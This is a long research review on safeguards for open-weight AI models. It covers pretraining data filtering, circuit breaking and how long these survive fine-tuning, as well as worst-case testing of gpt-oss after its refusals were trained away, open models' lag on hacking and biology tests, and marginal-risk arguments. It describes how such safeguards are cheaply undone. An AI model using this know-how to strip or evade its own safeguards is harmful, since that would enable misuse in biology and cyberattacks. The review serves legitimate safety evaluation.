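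Models whose training data had been filtered to remove a subject resisted later training on text about that subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. This was more than ten times as much as models with defences added after the initial training could resist. Training the filtered models on harmless text did not restore any of the missing knowledge.

As well as filtering out knowledge, the researchers tried teaching the model falsehoods. They had another model rewrite specialist papers, either with subtle errors or with constant references to school biology, and mixed these into the last stage of pretraining. This didn't work, because although the false documents made the models slightly slower to learn the real subject later, they often raised the filtered models' test scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents got the models used to the style of biology writing,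 which helped them pick up hints in the questions.

### When the information comes from outside

Models trained on filtered data can still use information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and tested models with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models answered well when given the summary. Circuit breaking was better at preventing these answers, because it interferes with the model's handling of the topic wherever the information comes from. Models with both defences were the most resistant, but every defence failed when the researchers combined further training with supplied documents.

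How much this matters depends on what people could do without the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model may add little. That seems right when the first paragraph answers the question, but it is less convincing for a beginner who has forty technical papers and needs to know which ones conflict and what to do next. The test questions were designed to be trivial for a non-expert who has the summary, so they don't show how well a filtered model can apply a document to a harder problem. A reasoning model would probably do this better than the simple models in the study.

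Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Two other groups removed toxic text from pretraining data and found that the resulting models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues think this is because a scientific fact is precise and appears in relatively few documents, while a model can be rude, or willing to help a criminal, without any particular knowledge. Most of the tests on DeepSeek's distilled models measured willingness to comply, so filtering wouldn't necessarily have improved those scores, though it would have made the models' compliance less useful.

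### How much is a tenfold advantage worth?

In the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly available AI models* (2025), co-author Stephen Casper says the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper itself is more cautious. It describes 10,000 training steps as not very many in absolute terms, since a person who can run 100 almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run more, and a few thousand extra cost very little.

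In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a run of the length used in *Deep Ignorance* costs about $50 in rented computing time, and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models withstood 10,000 training steps, while Maiwald and colleagues treat that number as the most needed to reverse the safeguard. On either reading, the defence is more than ten times as durable as a safeguard that costs a few dollars to undo.

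Training text adds to the cost of computing time. The experiment used specialist text that other researchers had already assembled, and those researchers reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and tests. O'Brien and colleagues therefore think that good training material could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expertise, and that material about truly dangerous work would be even harder to assemble. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how the quality of the material affects the result, and if poor material works nearly as well, most of the protection disappears.

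So the durability of filtering depends largely on how hard the missing information is to get, which varies a lot by subject.

### Filtering by companies

Few public studies train two large models to compare them, because doing so is expensive. Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, August 2025) trained pairs of models on data with and without material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Removing this material lowered accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance. Scores on general knowledge, prose and code didn't fall significantly.

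The effect is real but small, and the unfiltered model had little relevant knowledge to begin with. Anthropic also set its filter to spare harmless science, whereas O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much. Chen and colleagues left tests after further training to future work, so their study supports the claim that filtering is selective but provides no evidence on whether its effects last.

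They compared several ways of spotting harmful documents, and a large model that checked each document against written rules was the most accurate. But when they used it to recheck documents flagged by a filter that needed less compute, the resulting model had slightly more hazardous knowledge than one trained without filtering. They had measured accuracy on documents written by a language model, and real web pages are messier. A filter's accuracy at sorting documents therefore doesn't show that filtering changed what the trained model knows.

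OpenAI says in its model card for gpt-oss that it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, out of the pretraining data, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). But in the test that Casper and colleagues cite, filtering did little for gpt-oss. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien finds this hard to reconcile with the positive results from EleutherAI and Anthropic. Perhaps OpenAI's filter missed too much, or a stronger model can infer more of the removed material from ordinary science. Outsiders can't tell, because companies don't publish what they removed or how. EleutherAI's Stella Biderman told Fortune that companies keep these details secret because of competition and copyright worries.

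### Protein models

In October 2026, the UK institute and its collaborators published a less encouraging result. Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) instead of text. Biologists use them to predict how a protein will behave or what a mutation will do. These models are usually open-weight, and their main safeguard has been filtering virus data out of the pretraining data. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited this filtering to justify releasing the weights, so it matters whether the safeguard still works after someone changes them.

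The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Some saw all the available proteins, and others saw none from viruses or only a restricted selection. The researchers then gave them three kinds of task:

- filling in hidden parts of a protein sequence
- ranking the effects of mutations
- predicting which distant parts of a folded protein touch

Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins, and the effect was greater in larger models. As the unfiltered models grew, they got much better at ranking mutations in viral proteins. The filtered models improved only 36% as much on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. The loss on viral proteins was far from total, and on the folding task it was under three percentage points even in the largest model.

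The researchers then trained the filtered models on the viral data that had been left out. This returned average performance on the first two tasks to the level of the unfiltered models, and took less than $80 of computing time even for the largest model. The added training made the models slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but by much less than the gain.

A second group, Wei, Siegel and Henderson, reports limits to this safeguard in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes filtering in biological models as slowing or deterring misuse without blocking it, and warns that language models could help people get past the filtering. If that is right, a lack of machine learning skill will prevent less misuse of these models as coding assistants improve.

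### Why the two results differ

O'Brien and colleagues found filtering ten times more durable than other defences, while Maiwald and colleagues found that it could be undone for under $80. These findings are compatible because Maiwald and colleagues measured the cost of complete recovery and tested no other defence for comparison. By their estimates, the computing costs are similar in both cases, and filtering could still be far better than any defence added later.

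Differences in the data explain much of the remaining gap. Protein sequences are mostly public, so Maiwald and colleagues reasonably left out the cost of finding them. The filtered protein models could also train on the full set of sequences that the filter had withheld. The language models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained on a specialist collection much smaller than what the strict filter had removed. Relearning a subject from a sample should be slower than from the full set. Nobody has run both experiments under matching conditions, so it isn't clear how much of the gap this accounts for.

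The effect of model size is harder to interpret. The largest protein model needed three to six times as much computing power to recover as one about a fifth of its size, mostly because it uses about four times as much for each token it processes. Maiwald and colleagues also report that larger models needed more data to recover, because filtering had reduced their performance more. Rathi (2026), working with Alec Radford, likewise found that filtering becomes more effective as language models grow. They removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, and tried to suppress medical knowledge while keeping biology. If this trend continues, recovery might eventually require a lot of computing power for very large models. It may require little for small ones, since the smallest protein models had recovered by the first check. But the largest protein model is smaller than most of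 DeepSeek's distilled models, and predicting amino acids is very different from answering questions, so this isn't strong evidence about a 7-billion-parameter chatbot.

The protein study also has limits. The team trained each model only once, stopped earlier than the original developers of this type of model did, and chose a model family that was never especially good with viruses. The effect of filtering was still growing when training stopped, so longer training would probably have made it larger. The tests measure how well a model predicts things about viral proteins, which isn't the same as the ability to cause harm.

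One finding does favour filtering, or at least controlling data. When the team removed only some groups of viruses from the training data, the models got worse mostly on those groups and didn't readily compensate using what they had learned about other viruses. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone isn't a robust safeguard and that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary. Restricting data is an old idea in biology and has a mixed history.

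### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

An unwanted ability can overlap with one that customers want, as hacking does with programming. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model of about 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training. According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises in the reinforcement learning. It removed both before the release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

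Moonshot then did something unusual for a company and published the comparison. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

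The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the gain it would otherwise have made over Kimi K3. Breaking into software uses many of the same skills as writing and debugging it, so a model still trained on programming exercises will probably keep much of its hacking ability. Moonshot could also leave security material out of only the new training, because it started from a finished Kimi K3, and anything K3 had learned earlier was already in the weights. A developer distilling into an existing model has the same problem.

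Moonshot says it didn't want open weights to advance the limits of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It adds that defenders need capable open models too, for example to check old software that nobody reviews. On Moonshot's own test, the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open-weight model to below it. The marginal risk of the release is therefore smaller than an 81% score suggests, at least for people who could already run DeepSeek's model. The reported comparison covers only the model as released, with no attempt to restore the missing 9.5 points through further training. It is therefore evidence of how much filtering removes, but not of how durable the removal is.

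### How a durability test can flatter a defence

O'Brien and colleagues note that the tampering they tried sets only a minimum on what someone could get out of the model, since other attacks might succeed where theirs failed. They went further than the earlier studies they compared, many of which stopped after dozens or hundreds of training steps. A defence that would fail at step 600 passes a test that ends at step 500, even though the remaining 100 steps would take almost no compute.

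Testing defences against one threat at a time has a similar effect. Filtering and circuit breaking, used together, did not hold up when the researchers combined further training with supplied documents. In separate tests, filtering had held up well against further training, and circuit breaking had held up well against supplied documents.

The question format can also affect the result. In one experiment, O'Brien and colleagues interfered directly with the models' internal activity. The filtered models then seemed to know a surprising amount on multiple-choice questions, but not when they had to judge each answer separately. The researchers suspect that the interference taught the models a general trick for multiple-choice tests. The multiple-choice test made the defence look worse than it was. A test could also make a defence look better than it is, if the defence disrupts the model's ability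 to answer in the required format but leaves its knowledge intact.

A safeguard can also appear to work because the model is broken. If tampering or the defence itself leaves a model unable to write coherent sentences, it will fail a test of dangerous knowledge along with every other test. Testers have to measure both ordinary and hazardous abilities, before and after they change the weights, to tell whether the safeguard held or the model broke.

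Researchers test a defence for weeks with the methods available at the time, but the weights stay public permanently. Maiwald and colleagues tried only one way of recovering the lost abilities, and they think cheaper ones plausibly exist. Computing power has also tended to get cheaper. A defence in an open-weight model therefore has to withstand methods devised after its release.

For open-weight models, the UK institute ranks curating the training data and audits by outsiders above other measures. The auditors would get full access to the model, including permission to modify it. These audits would catch some of these problems. They also lead to a different kind of test, which assumes that the safeguards will fail and measures what the model can then do.

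### What researchers have tested on distilled reasoning models

Most of the evidence on durable defences comes from models unlike DeepSeek's distilled models. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were not trained as assistants, wrote no chains of thought, and were weaker than other open models of their size. The closest match is an experiment by Lee and colleagues, which O'Brien and colleagues describe. It used distillation as the defence, training student models on filtered data so that they would learn a teacher's wanted abilities without the unwanted ones. The unwanted abilities stayed suppressed under further training, but the students had at most 500 million parameters and the tests stopped after 500 training steps.

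| Defence | Tested on | Result after changes to the weights | Tested on distilled reasoning models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Many models, including a DeepSeek student | People can undo it quickly and cheaply | Yes |
| Circuit breaking and related methods | 6.9-billion-parameter language models | Withstood less than a tenth of the training that filtering did | No |
| Filtering before pretraining | The same language models | Withstood up to 10,000 steps | No |
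| Filtering before pretraining | Protein models of up to 3 billion parameters | Average performance recovered for under $80 | No |
| Distilling on filtered data | Students of up to 500 million parameters | Held for up to 500 steps | No, the students were not reasoning models |
| Removing data after pretraining | Kimi K3.1 Pro | No reported test | No |

The studies that retrained DeepSeek's distilled models to be safer, such as *RealSafe-R1*, measured refusals and resistance to jailbreaks, but didn't then alter the weights to test whether the new safeguards would survive.

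Filtering might work for a distilled model if the developer filtered a small model's pretraining data and only then distilled reasoning into the model, using mathematics and programming problems. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* didn't regain their missing knowledge when they trained on harmless text, and distillation seems to teach a model how to work through problems more readily than it teaches facts. The student might therefore learn to reason and stay ignorant of the filtered subject.

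Filtering hazardous material out of the student's training data could fail in at least two ways. A student that reasons well may be able to work out some of what the filter removed, or make much better use of documents that a user supplies. The teacher may also know the hazardous material and include some of it in answers on related subjects, so the developer would have to filter those answers too. A developer could test for both problems by distilling the same teacher into a filtered and an unfiltered copy of one small model. The *Deep Ignorance* models are public and come in both versions, so the experiment would be fairly cheap by the field's standards.

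## Capability tests that assume the safeguards are gone

Researchers have hardly tested whether the safeguards in distilled reasoning models survive changes to the weights. A cautious developer would assume that they don't and test what the model can do without them before releasing it, which is the idea behind worst-case evaluation.

Developers of open-weight models have often estimated possible harm by counting how many unsafe requests the model refuses. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that these counts describe the released version, which a determined attacker would alter. When they tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while an altered version beat OpenAI's approximate baseline for human experts.

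To estimate marginal risk, testers also have to compare the altered model with what is already available.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tested how capable an attacker could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with machine learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train gpt-oss further but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they trained the model to stop refusing, then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in each subject. OpenAI kept the altered versions private.

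The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with three open-weight models: R1-0528 (a later version of DeepSeek-R1), Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. They chose o3 because OpenAI had already judged it below "High", a danger threshold in the company's safety policy. A model counts as High in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. If the altered gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it was presumably below High too.

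| Test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory know-how | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Written questions on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
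| Four outside biology tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with web access |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

The outside tests came from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability that open-weight models already offered, without significantly advancing the frontier.

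OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the altered model didn't reach High in either subject. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release the weights.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model web access. Neither helped much with hacking, because the original model never refused the hacking tests and rarely found anything useful online. It mostly failed because of mistakes such as managing its time badly, misusing its tools or abandoning a promising approach. Models that get better at long tasks in general would therefore probably get better at hacking too, even if nobody trained them for it.

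Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss extra training but tested the other open-weight models more or less as released. This uneven comparison probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added, which strengthens the conclusion about marginal risk. However, the study didn't establish how dangerous the other models could become with the same training.

"Worst case" is also a slight overstatement. The researchers list several ways a real attacker might do better, including larger training sets, more elaborate software around the model, and further training on the material that OpenAI had filtered out. Their scores are better read as a minimum for what the altered weights can do.

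The study also helps explain why filtering seemed to do so little for gpt-oss. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology-related datasets and compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data it hadn't cut this way. The two did about equally well in biology. But half of a large collection may still cover most of a subject, so this result is weak evidence about the much stricter filtering in *Deep Ignorance*.

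### OpenAI as judge of its own release

OpenAI designed the tests, set the danger threshold, ran most of the experiments and decided whether to publish the weights. But it asked outsiders to check the method, including METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine, and METR thought OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent. One recommendation led OpenAI to fix a biology test that had been overestimating performance.

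OpenAI considered only those METR suggestions that it could carry out within 14 working days, and didn't ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. METR says these terms didn't change its conclusions, although OpenAI had it remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study.

METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI didn't reveal its internal thresholds for High in biology or explain how it had chosen them, though it said it had set them in advance. This weakens the argument that relies on the model being weaker than o3, because METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold and outsiders couldn't see where that threshold was. o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. In July 2025, OpenAI had also started treating a newer product, ChatGPT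 Agent, as High.

I don't think this makes the study untrustworthy. Its results are fairly detailed, and some reflect poorly on the company's own data filtering.

 But an outsider can check the scores more easily than the decision that OpenAI based on them.

### Model size and the safety gap

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues compared models' dangerous capabilities with and without safeguards, and called the difference in scores the "safety gap". They tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and found that the gap was wider in larger models.

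We would expect this result if refusals hide knowledge and larger models have more of it. Removing the refusals from a very small model exposes little, because the model couldn't have given a good answer anyway. The result is mildly reassuring about the smallest distilled models, and less so about those with 32 or 70 billion parameters.

The safety gap is easy to misread, though, because a model that rarely refuses can have a small one. Suppose one model scores 10% on a hazardous task with its safeguards and 60% without them, a gap of 50 points. Another model that never learned to refuse scores 60% both times. Its gap is zero, but it is just as capable and easier to misuse. Many of DeepSeek's distilled models refused so little that they could have a small gap for this reason. For these models, the score without safeguards is more informative than the gap.

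Size is also a less reliable guide to ability when models are trained through distillation or to reason. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has about a sixth as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b and can run in 16 gigabytes of memory. It scored 91.7% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, against the larger model's 92.5%. The gap was wider on graduate-level science questions, at 71.5% against 80.1%. As with DeepSeek's student models, the smaller model fell further behind on knowledge than on reasoning.

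Wallace and colleagues altered and tested only the larger gpt-oss model. This makes sense if the larger model is more capable at every dangerous task, but it doesn't account for the many more people who can run the smaller one. They also warn that even small open-weight models could reach High capability if progress continues at a similar pace.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

If a closed model can already do something dangerous, it is useful to know how soon an open-weight model might do the same. Researchers usually estimate this by taking an open-weight model's score and looking up when a closed model first reached it.

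The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran this kind of test for hacking in July 2026. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI used 70 short tasks, some suitable for a technically minded beginner and others requiring up to a decade of experience. It also used simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself.

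On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The newsletter Import AI (2026) puts the gap at 4.3 months. On the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives this comparison less weight because it rests on fewer tests.

The headline range slightly understates how far behind the study's other open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was. It was about five months behind on the short tasks, but on the main simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading model for hacking. V4-Pro's main advantage was price. A full run on that network cost an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro, $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either Claude model. Someone who can afford many attempts may care more about the lower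 price than about a few months' difference in ability.

Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before its weights became public. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
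| Score for developing attacks on known software flaws | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws on which the model gained full control (of 41) | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The testers switched off the closed models' external safeguards, so the table compares what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

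Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven of ten. The average of 17 steps does not show that success. If every attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. But ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Wallace and colleagues write that repeated attempts are practical for someone privately searching public code for flaws, but risky for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

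The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on hacking. This is plausible, since a student model may copy a teacher's answers without gaining all the skills behind them, but it is a guess. By Moonshot's own figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro improved greatly after more post-training, so any limit caused by distillation was probably not fixed.

Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 by October 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked it first among open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, at a level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

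### One comparison in detail

The most recent figure is for general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index that combines many tests and found that the best open-weight model was about three months behind on 3 December 2026. The calculation goes like this:

1. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the index, the highest of any open-weight model.
2. The first publicly available closed model to reach that level was Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September 2026.
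3. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, 64 days later. This is the lag at release.
4. By 3 December, another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model, so the current lag was 93 days.

The 64-day and 93-day estimates are both correct, and neither model changed in the time between them. The current lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a stronger open-weight model, and then it drops. An estimate made just after such a release will therefore be smaller than one made just before.

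The lag at release has also varied a lot. Raschka puts it at 71 days for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model in December 2026. These four numbers show no obvious trend.

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the difference between the three-month and seven-month lags comes from what the tests measured. Raschka measured general ability and Barry measured hacking. A model can be close to the frontier on average but well behind it in a particular skill. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index in the first part of 2026, but its *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months even on understanding photos of furniture assembly.

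Test results can also depend on whether developers can see the tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag the frontier by roughly 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model for a public test, or train on its questions by accident, and either would make the model look closer to the frontier than it is.

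Researchers also have to decide which closed models to count. Raschka leaves out models that aren't publicly available, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, only to selected organisations. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argue in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that an open-weight model had similar skills about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, and they compare when a skill appeared, which is looser than comparing scores on an index.

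### Is there a figure for biology?

There doesn't seem to be a comparable public series for biology, and AISI says explicitly that its hacking results don't support conclusions about other abilities. The closest thing is an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that this evaluation, which included biology tasks, put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models. An estimate of "a few months" in a news report is much weaker evidence than dated scores on a fixed set of tests.

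OpenAI's study gives a rough estimate, at one point in time, of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. On SecureBio's tests, the altered gpt-oss was about equal to o3, released less than four months earlier. That gap is a minimum, because an older closed model might have reached the same score and gpt-oss was still behind o3 on most of OpenAI's own biology tests. Repeating SecureBio's tests on each major open-weight and closed model would show how the lag changes over time.

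The question is more pressing now that companies treat some closed models as dangerous in this area. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as reaching the lower of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers weapons that already exist. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High more than a year earlier. If open-weight models trailed closed ones in biology by ten months, the longest lag AISI measured for hacking, one would have matched ChatGPT Agent by about May 2026. But the hacking lag may not apply to biology, and the two companies' thresholds may not mean the same thing.

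### What a lag of a few months means

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar ones without safeguards. For example, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which Fasano and colleagues say used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

After a software flaw is found, someone has to fix it and users have to install the fix. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for about $1,000 per attack. Five months may be plenty of time for a browser company but far too little for a hospital with old equipment. Defences in biology can include new vaccines and laboratory rules, so a few months would usually cover even less of the work.

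The lag is also backward-looking, because it measures how long ago closed models were as good as today's open-weight ones. Defenders want to know how long open-weight models will take to match today's closed ones, which equals the lag only if both kinds of model keep improving at a steady pace. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that it saw in Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

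These lags describe the strongest open-weight models, which need expensive servers. A dangerous ability would probably take longer to reach distilled models small enough to run on a gaming graphics card. Even when an open model matches a closed model's score in biology, only trials with human participants can measure how much either model would help a novice in a laboratory.

### The marginal-risk debate

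Kapoor and colleagues applied their framework for assessing marginal risk to seven kinds of misuse, including scams, disinformation and biological weapons. It has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises:

1. Say who might misuse the model and how.
2. Work out how large the risk already is without open-weight models.
3. Work out how well existing defences cope with it.
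4. Give evidence of what releasing the weights would add.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss covers some of this well. It describes an attacker, compares test scores and discusses its uncertainties at length. But it measures existing risk only through other models' scores and hardly considers defences.

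The choice of baseline can determine the result. Wallace and colleagues included a version of o3 without refusals as a baseline, reasoning that an attacker might trick the public version or split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. If o3's safeguards worked well, attackers didn't really have that version, and comparing gpt-oss with it would make the release look less significant than it was. In August 2026, Casper and colleagues still considered it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

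Wallace and colleagues accept the usual objection to the marginal-risk argument, which is that small additions accumulate. They recommend also considering the absolute level of risk, in case a series of releases gradually pushes open-weight models to High or beyond.

The baseline has risen considerably since OpenAI's study. In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks without hints. By July 2026, Kimi K3 had completed one of AISI's. The networks were different, so these results don't measure the size of the change. Each new release could still look like a modest advance. Kimi K3 scored only eight points more than GLM-5.2 at developing attacks, and it was still far behind the best closed models. A developer that repeated OpenAI's comparison today could release a model much more capable than gpt-oss and truthfully report a small marginal risk.

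Supporters of the marginal-risk approach can fairly reply that withholding Kimi K3 wouldn't have removed GLM-5.2 from anyone's computer and would have denied legitimate users a better model. Kapoor and colleagues also expected marginal risk to change as models and defences improve, so they didn't claim that open weights would always be safe.

Marginal risk therefore seems useful for estimating the effect of one release but poorly suited to governing a long series of them. For a series, it would help to compare each new model with a fixed reference point, such as what was available on a particular date, as well as with its latest rivals. Tse and colleagues similarly ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend in capabilities has changed the appropriate threshold for release.

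### Proposals for better evaluations

Worst-case testing is still uncommon. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that developers mostly use evaluations designed for closed models, which miss risks specific to open weights. They proposed four evaluation practices and checked 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026 against them. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

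Tse and colleagues add that risk estimates for open-weight models should come with wider margins of uncertainty, because nobody can be sure how long the safeguards will last. METR would like developers to publish their danger thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next. If a new test requires a change, METR suggests that developers share the new threshold before running the evaluation, so that they can't adjust it to fit the result.

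These proposals are easiest to apply to a large company that publishes its own model. METR describes a case that OpenAI's study omitted, in which a biology start-up retrains gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and then publishes the new weights. The start-up might unintentionally increase the model's dangerous abilities, and OpenAI's tests wouldn't cover the new model. Distillation creates the same problem, because the student is a new model with different abilities, and the group that made it may lack the money and expertise to repeat a study like OpenAI's.

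## Trials that measure how much AI helps people with biological work

OpenAI's tests of the altered gpt-oss measured what the model could do, but a person would still have to turn its answers into results. Researchers can measure how much people gain from a model (its uplift) by giving it to some of them and not others. In the largest trial in a real laboratory, novices with AI completed the main tasks about as often as novices without it. Some computer-based trials found much larger effects. Nobody seems to have published a trial of a small distilled reasoning model with its safeguards removed, so the existing trials are only indirect evidence about such models.

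### Why a benchmark score is not uplift

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a commentary from METR (2026). This result doesn't show that o3 can help a novice as much as an expert could. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that experts write such questions and use technical terms. These experts have already decided which details matter. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know what to report to the model, whether its answer is wrong, or what to ask next.

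The novice also needs suitable materials, working equipment and time to repeat failed steps. Some of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work and find hard to put into words. A model can explain how to keep a sample uncontaminated, but the novice still has to do it.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) warns that tests built from published charts and images may miss the failed experiments and conflicting observations of ordinary laboratory work. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave models the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the marking criteria. They did better with a one-sentence hint, which a novice could rarely supply. This improvement suggests that they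 had relevant knowledge but failed to identify when it applied.

A benchmark can also underestimate how useful a model is. The model usually gets only one attempt at each question, while a person can spend hours with several models, compare their answers and return to them when something goes wrong.

### How a controlled trial works

Researchers recruit people with similar skills and randomly assign them to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone. If participants chose their own group, those who chose AI might also be more motivated or capable. The comparison group needs the internet because an attacker would have it anyway, and without it the trial would count information people could have found online as help from the AI. Graders shouldn't know which group produced the results.

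Asking volunteers to make a weapon would be irresponsible, so the trials use substitute tasks. Volunteers may do harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills, or write plans that experts grade. Written plans are cheaper and cover more of the process, but the experts have to guess whether a plan would work. Laboratory tasks show whether people can do the work, but they usually cover less of the process.

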